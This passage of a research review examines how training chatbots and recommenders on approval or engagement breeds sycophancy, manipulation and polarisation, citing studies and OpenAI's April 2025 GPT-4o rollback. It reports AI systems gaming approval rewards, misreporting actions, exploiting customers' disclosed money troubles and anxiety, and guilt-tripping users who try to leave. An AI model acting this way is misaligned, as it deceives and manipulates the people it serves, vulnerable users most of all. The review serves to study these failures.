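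Evidence from real people supports part of the simulation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies for which Anthropic had recorded people's choices. GPT-4 labelled the differences within each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice. People favoured truthful replies and replies that matched the user's beliefs. Matching beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

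Sharma and colleagues then tested how the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored replies to 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a correction with no explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

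Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 drafts made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model, however, made it more likely to repeat mistakes and to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval is only one of its causes.

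In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the approval of real users. People can mark a reply from Meta's AI chatbot with a heart, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the weight on predicted hearts while keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety fixed.

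| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version received at least a million messages in the live test. The share of replies with hearts rose 28%, from 0.10% to about 0.13%. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But users often give a heart when saying goodbye, so the model learned to end conversations early. In some chats with unclear messages, it said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

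Approval and engagement may have diverged in this test, because a model that keeps saying goodbye gives people less reason to continue. In earlier data, users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But this correlation does not show that training for hearts would bring people back, and the test did not measure retention.

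Han and colleagues confirm that a model can exploit real users' approval even when it has other rewards. The problems they found were much milder than in the simulation, although safety scores fell slightly and the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. They did not check whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. If 2% of Meta's users were vulnerable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts would have come from them. It is unknown whether that is enough for a model to learn from. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery is another case from a deployed product.

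### Different signals teach different habits

The type of approval a company rewards also affects what a model learns. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot, along with users' responses to them. They trained separate reward models to predict different user reactions, then used each model to pick the highest-scoring of 20 draft replies.

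In the table, the preference lead is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the chosen reply, minus the share in which they preferred BlenderBot's usual one. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction the reward model predicted | Preference lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
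|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot reply) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes something positive | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user writes something joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The positive and joyful reactions also had to be at least five words long. Only the 12.0-point and 9.5-point leads were clearly larger than chance would produce.

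Rewarding the model for any user reply produced the most controversial messages, and Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking users may have led them to answer once more. It also did not produce messages that people liked better. Of the signals Chai tested, the one most similar to this raised retention the least.

However, training a chatbot to elicit joyful reactions is not safe in every conversation. The vulnerable users in the therapy simulation were pleased with the advice that harmed them. Pang and colleagues also warn that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing serious matters, such as injustice or a user's misfortune.

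### Follow-ups on newer models

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. GPT-4o mini played 20 people who chose between two versions, and the researchers trained each model on the version the majority preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of each version.

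GPT-4o then checked the texts for five problems, such as false claims about a product. These problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, however, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the other increases were small in absolute terms. False claims in Qwen's sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%.

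El and Zou also tested whether real people agreed with the simulated audience. People chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the training had made the text more persuasive to humans too. Because each text addressed a whole audience, the experiment shows that rewarding approval can encourage deception even without personal information about individual readers.

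*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a study of the use of personal weaknesses, but with hidden instructions instead of training. Each model was instructed to promote an option it would not otherwise recommend. For example, an airline's assistant had to steer a customer towards a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. When the customer said money was tight, one model gave that as a reason to take the voucher.

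Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to promote it. Among the nine open models, such arguments were 10.4 percentage points more common when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no issue. Mentioning anxiety added 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were not more likely to receive these arguments. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

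Most of these models could therefore exploit a weakness that a customer disclosed, given an incentive. Rewarding approval might create that incentive, but the study did not test this. Two other projects test for manipulation directly, unlike the older sycophancy tests. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models in long conversations with GPT-4o as the user, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses human participants in the US, the UK and India. Neither compares a model before and after training on approval, and none of these follow-ups repeats the 2% experiment.

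### Recommenders that change what users want

Ranking can create a similar incentive when a company trains a recommender to maximize engagement over a long period. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, the recommender can raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated 1,000 users whose tastes drifted towards whatever the feed could easily satisfy. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. They compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole simulation.

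They also scored the chosen items against the users' original tastes and against the tastes the users would have developed with random recommendations. They rewarded a third recommender for both scores as well as for engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
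| Long-term engagement plus both other scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but only by changing its users' tastes. Its choices would have had slightly negative value to users with their original tastes. Adding the other scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which shifting users' tastes would raise engagement, and they note that real feeds may not offer the same opportunity.

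*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a political feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumes that seeing an opposing article makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 recommendations remain, the feed recovers that loss if the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 1.5 percentage points.

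The recommender learned this strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's politics, showed mostly opposing articles in the second quarter, and then showed mostly articles that the now more partisan user would click. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users but not with centrists, because opposing articles did not make them more partisan. A simple policy that tried sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the most popular one earned similar rewards. Polarizing users therefore earned barely more reward than catering to their existing views, but training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy.

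### What generation adds

Systems that rank existing posts and systems that generate replies can therefore both learn to treat users differently according to what those users reward. The political recommender distinguished users by their clicks, and the therapy chatbot distinguished them by notes or conversation. Both systems' rewards depended on a user's reaction, which the system could influence.

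The assistant benefited from its influence on users much sooner than the political recommender did. The recommender gave up clicks early in a session to gain more later, and the version that optimized only for immediate engagement shifted tastes much less than the long-term one. Williams and colleagues got harmful behaviour by rewarding conversations with only one or two replies from the assistant. They also tried up to ten replies, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much further. Limiting a system to short-term rewards may therefore protect feed users better than it protects people who talk to an assistant.

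A feed could show the pharmacist articles that glamorize gambling, but it would be unlikely to contain one endorsing a plan to sell medication from that pharmacy. The assistant wrote its endorsement for one person, using details that person had just disclosed. When the assistant also acts for the user, as in the booking conversations, it can win approval by misreporting what it did.

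## Experiments with people: how much tailoring and agreement change behaviour

The simulated therapy chatbot could use both notes about its user and what the user had just said. Either can be used without the other. A company can write a message based on facts it already holds, such as a person's age or politics, without any conversation, and a chatbot can respond to what someone has just said while knowing nothing else about them. A feed can use facts about the user to choose an existing post, but the post was written earlier for other readers, so its text is not tailored to those facts or to what the user has just said.

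Experiments on the use of personal facts mostly measure persuasion, such as a change of opinion or a donation, while experiments on dialogue mostly measure liking, such as ratings or a stated wish to use a product again. Few experiments measure continued use, which is the only one of these outcomes that counts as engagement.

### Using facts about the reader

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured persuasion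 by the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human who had no personal facts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81% figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal facts. When GPT-4 with the facts is compared to GPT-4 without them, the odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in *Author Correction*. With only 150 people in each of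 these two groups, the experiment could not measure the effect precisely.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran far larger experiments. In total, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

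- They told the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons the participant had given for it.
- They trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts, such as age and party.
- They gave the same information to a reward model, which chose the most persuasive of several drafts.

On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point. Other changes usually had larger effects:

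| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using a reward model to choose among drafts from leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Using a reward model to choose among drafts from open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
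| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

Conversation therefore added about seven or eight times as much persuasion as personal information did. Some of this came from conversations being longer and having room for more facts, rather than from responding to the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, and that several changes that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

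The experiments also provide a little evidence about how long people choose to keep talking. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive full pay, but the conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This average covers all the persuasive conversations, so it does not show whether personal information made people stay longer.

### Why studies of tailoring disagree

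Earlier studies also had mixed results on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. According to the review in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), Matz and colleagues found that people rated messages a language model had tailored to them as more persuasive than generic ones, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, nor did Timm and colleagues. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization. Most of the others tested generic messages, often by having people rate a single fixed text.

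Studies disagree partly because they compare tailored text with different baselines. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that several large studies found little benefit from tailoring over strong generic prompts. Tailoring can improve more on a weak generic message. The headline result from Salvi and colleagues looks especially large because its baseline was a human opponent.

Small experiments can detect only large effects, so those that report a clear benefit tend to overstate it. The interval for the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal facts includes both an effect near zero and one that more than doubles the odds, so it is compatible with the small effect in the larger study.

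Stored facts about a person may also be less useful when the conversation itself reveals that person's views. In the larger study, even models without personal information had access to what participants wrote about the issue. In the debates, participants argued an assigned side, so their messages may have revealed less about their own views, which could have made personal facts more useful.

Finally, different people may find the same arguments convincing. Tailoring an argument works only if groups respond to it differently, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether they do. In terms of the earlier taste-space example, persuasiveness might have only a few dimensions, so one good message would suit almost everyone.

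Personal data could still matter more for engagement than for persuasion. On the Indian video app, removing tailoring reduced the time people spent by 35%. A feed needs personal data to predict which subjects interest someone, because people's interests vary widely. Someone using an assistant names the subject in the first message, so stored facts about them add less.

### Comparisons with human writing

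Few experiments compare generated text with text that people wrote, and fewer also vary the tailoring. Caffier and colleagues did both in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited a very different person.

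Participants divided a bonus of $0.10 between themselves and the charities, pressed a like, neutral or dislike button, and rated how persuasive each post was. In both experiments, GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money and received better reactions and ratings. Tailoring had less consistent effects. Posts tailored to someone else did worse in the first experiment, and posts tailored to the reader did better in the second.

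The outcomes were therefore persuasion and liking. Caffier and colleagues call the button presses engagement, but participants had to react to every post, so the presses do not show whether anyone would have stopped scrolling to read one. The human writers were behavioural science students and postgraduates in the first experiment and members of the public in the second, so professional fundraisers might have done better.

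Other comparisons with human writing also rely on ratings. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, readers found ChatGPT's messages more persuasive on some themes, such as side effects, but preferred human-written messages about the convenience of getting vaccinated. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which people rated stories GPT-4 had personalized for them more engaging than generic AI stories or human-written ones.

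None of these experiments compared a generated text with the best of a large pool of existing posts, which is what a feed would offer. The human-written texts were made for the experiments, and no ranker selected the one each participant was predicted to like most.

### Agreeing with what the reader says

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people react when a chatbot takes their side. They first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time.

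The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products did, and the other disapproved.

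After the live chats, people who had used the agreeable version rated their likelihood of returning 0.61 points (13%) higher on a seven-point scale. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after agreeable replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

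These results concern liking and changes in judgment. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not check whether they did. Their comparison also exaggerates the advantage of agreement over a neutral reply, because the other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. They had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

In the imagined conflicts, even a prewritten reply, with no live conversation, raised people's stated likelihood of returning when it agreed with them, by 0.83 points in one experiment and 0.96 in the other. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised that likelihood by a further 0.67 points, although AI had written all the replies.

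In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. One chatbot was agreeable, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. The agreeable chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

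The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to talk with one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks, or to a control group with no chatbot. Participants felt increasingly understood by the agreeable chatbot, even though the researchers erased its record of each conversation afterwards. Its users said they were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people.

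The schedule determined how often people used the chatbots, so this experiment does not measure continued use either. It does suggest that a chatbot can make someone feel understood without storing anything about them.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions on Reddit's largest ChatGPT community. Some users complained that constant praise wasted time and made the answers less credible, while others sought affirmation when they were isolated or coping with trauma. People who post about flattery are not typical users, but their comments show how the same agreeable style could attract some people and drive others away.

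### Making a chatbot warmer

A chatbot can also encourage attachment through its manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the internal activity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Adding the vector made the model's replies warmer and more personal, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims of past experiences. Subtracting it made them colder and more formal.

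The researchers created five versions this way and assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of them. These participants had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones in the four-week trial.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Difference between warmer and colder versions |
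|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be due to chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Moderate warmth worked best. The warmest version was less appealing than the moderately warm one, perhaps because people found claims of human experience off-putting.

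The appeal of warmth also faded. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because they had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who trained a model on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how appealing warmth is after a month.

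Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, grew over the month, particularly among users of the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning that they became sadder about stopping while liking the chatbot less. They estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show this pattern. Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness.

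All these outcomes are ratings or intentions. The closest thing to a measure of behaviour was an optional farewell message at the end, which took participants extra time. Overall, 44% sent one, but the warmer versions did not receive reliably more farewells than the colder ones. Because participants had agreed to chat every weekday, the trial cannot show whether a warm chatbot would bring people back more often.

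Kirk and colleagues also directly tested the effect of personal data by letting the model read earlier conversations with some participants but not others. Participants rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with this access and 33 without it. They did not find the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful when it had access, but they did see it as slightly more like a friend and rated AI as seeming slightly more conscious. Even when the model could not read earlier chats, people thought the warmer versions were more personalized than the colder ones, so a friendly manner can make people feel that a chatbot knows them.

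### Replying to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured continued use, starting with how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages with an app's chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times with each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. The test cannot show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

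To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six fixed replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Those who stayed received a small payment for the extra time, but did not know about it when they made their decision.

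The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The plain goodbye in that experiment had slightly different wording.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
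| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is so large partly because people who received a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

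Engagement rose without any increase in liking, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the most effective reply, while anger led some people to answer the more forceful ones. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot.

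The most effective reply also carried little risk for a company, since it did not make people more likely to say they would stop using the app. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It therefore did not depend on a long relationship with the chatbot, though fifteen minutes is much shorter than the relationships some users of companion apps develop.

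The researchers had picked these replies in advance from ones sent by real apps, so Jessie did not generate them, and they used no facts about the recipient. The effect depended on sending a suitable line when the person tried to leave, which a product could do by choosing from a short list. Generation was needed afterwards, for GPT-4 to continue the conversation with anyone who answered.

The extra time may also be small compared with total use. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye. If the most effective reply added 82 seconds to each of those, the average conversation would be 9 to 19 seconds longer. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so heavy users would encounter the tactic more often. But each participant encountered it only once, and someone who saw the same promise of "one more thing" every evening might soon ignore it.

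## Records from deployed assistants and AI-generated video feeds

Records from deployed products cover far more people than these experiments do, but they are weaker evidence about causes because companies often change several things at once and publish few figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

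In the first post, OpenAI attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that it first teaches a model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also included newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations.

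Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. To see how this could happen, consider an invented example in which the main reward gives an honest reply 7 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs-based reward gives them 7 and 9. If the thumbs-based reward makes up a fifth of the total, the honest reply still scores higher, 7 to 6.6. If instead the memory change alone adds 0.5 to the flattering reply's total, the honest reply still scores higher, 7 to 6.5. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.1 to 7, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the thumbs-based reward, so its share of the effect is uncertain.

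Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

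By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

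Meta detected the failure of version 12 of its characters through an A/B test, in which users sent fewer messages. OpenAI's update did well in its A/B tests, so OpenAI got no warning from them.

### Later reporting on GPT-4o

Two newspaper investigations add details from inside OpenAI, mostly from unnamed employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, describes how the company chose the April update from a handful of candidates. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep conversations going.

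If the employees' account is right, HH raised return visits as well as approval. An A/B test can show that a new version caused such a rise, but not which of its changes was responsible. The employees gave no figures, and the public had HH for only a few days, too short to show whether the gain would have lasted.

OpenAI called the late-March version it restored more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the March one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it did not want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

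GPT-4o had also learned from another approval signal, users' choices between two replies. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to make such choices millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on LUPO were not noticeably better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, but they did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' replies and vote for one. The training had apparently made the replies more appealing without making the model more capable.

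The approach also significantly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, according to the Journal. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, but the Journal gives no number. It cites internal dashboards, which track use over time. ChatGPT was already growing quickly, so a rise on a dashboard is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

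In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less agreeable. Users objected to the launch and the removal of older models, in what Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When the company retired it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. The figure shows that a small group was strongly attached to the model, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-4o's style had raised use when everyone got it by default.

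Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. But Google's Gemini app had recently become more popular, so competition could also explain any weakness in ChatGPT's growth. In December, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals" and to personalize more. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing.

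The possible harm to users is harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went to hospital. Some doctors think that chatbots can cause or worsen such crises by telling vulnerable people what they want to hear. Others, including OpenAI, say it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed and whether these people would have become ill anyway. These cases cannot settle the question because there is no comparison group of similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

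### Offers at the end of a reply

An assistant can also prolong a conversation by ending its reply with a question or an offer. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarizes an Atlantic article by Lila Shroff, who calls the practice "chatbait". In one conversation, ChatGPT kept offering Shroff headache remedies, each supposedly faster than the last. It also offered things it could not provide, such as links to playlists. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were more likely to answer and stop. On Instagram, Meta's chatbots sent Shroff unprompted messages such as "Miss me?"

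OpenAI says it aims to be helpful, not to prolong conversations for their own sake. An offer to do more can be useful, for example when someone who asked for a recipe also wants a shopping list. But each accepted offer adds messages, even if the first reply could have included the same material. In the companion app experiment, the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking, but it came after a goodbye, and it appealed to curiosity more openly than most offers do.

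Shroff's examples do not show how often assistants make these offers or whether the offers increase return visits. A company could test the effect on return visits by removing the offers for a random group of users. It is also unclear whether training on approval produces the offers. When Meta trained its assistant to earn hearts, the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. The offers could instead come from written instructions, annotators' preferences or a reward for longer conversations.

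### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o update showed that users can approve of a model that a company later judges harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 1.5 million individual conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms:

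- Reality distortion, such as confirming a user's belief that the government is following them.
- Value judgment distortion, such as telling a user who is right in a quarrel when the user has handed that judgment to the assistant.
- Action distortion, such as writing romantic messages that a user sends word for word.

One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs of "actualized" disempowerment, where the harm had apparently happened. For example, a user might act on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, or regret sending a message that Claude had written.

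To study approval, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They calculated the share of positive ratings and compared it with the share for all rated conversations. The last two columns of the table give the results.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Actualized, share of conversations | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when actualized |
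|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

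Approval was probably lower for actualized value judgment and action distortion because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. People who had adopted a false belief usually did not realize it, so they had no reason to complain. A company that trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore be warned of only some harms, and only if users returned to the same conversation to report what had happened.

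The ratings do not show that people prefer disempowering replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone who got forty messages of good advice and one overconfident verdict on a partner's character might have approved of the advice. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, and people who ask an assistant to settle personal questions may be more generous raters. The pattern did hold within each subject area, so it did not arise only because people rate personal conversations more highly than technical ones.

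The severity ratings are imprecise too. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a difference of one level, from "mild" to "moderate", can determine whether the researchers counted a conversation. The study also covered only Claude, and other assistants attract different users and behave differently.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise was gradual and continued for months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or better models may have given people fewer technical failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

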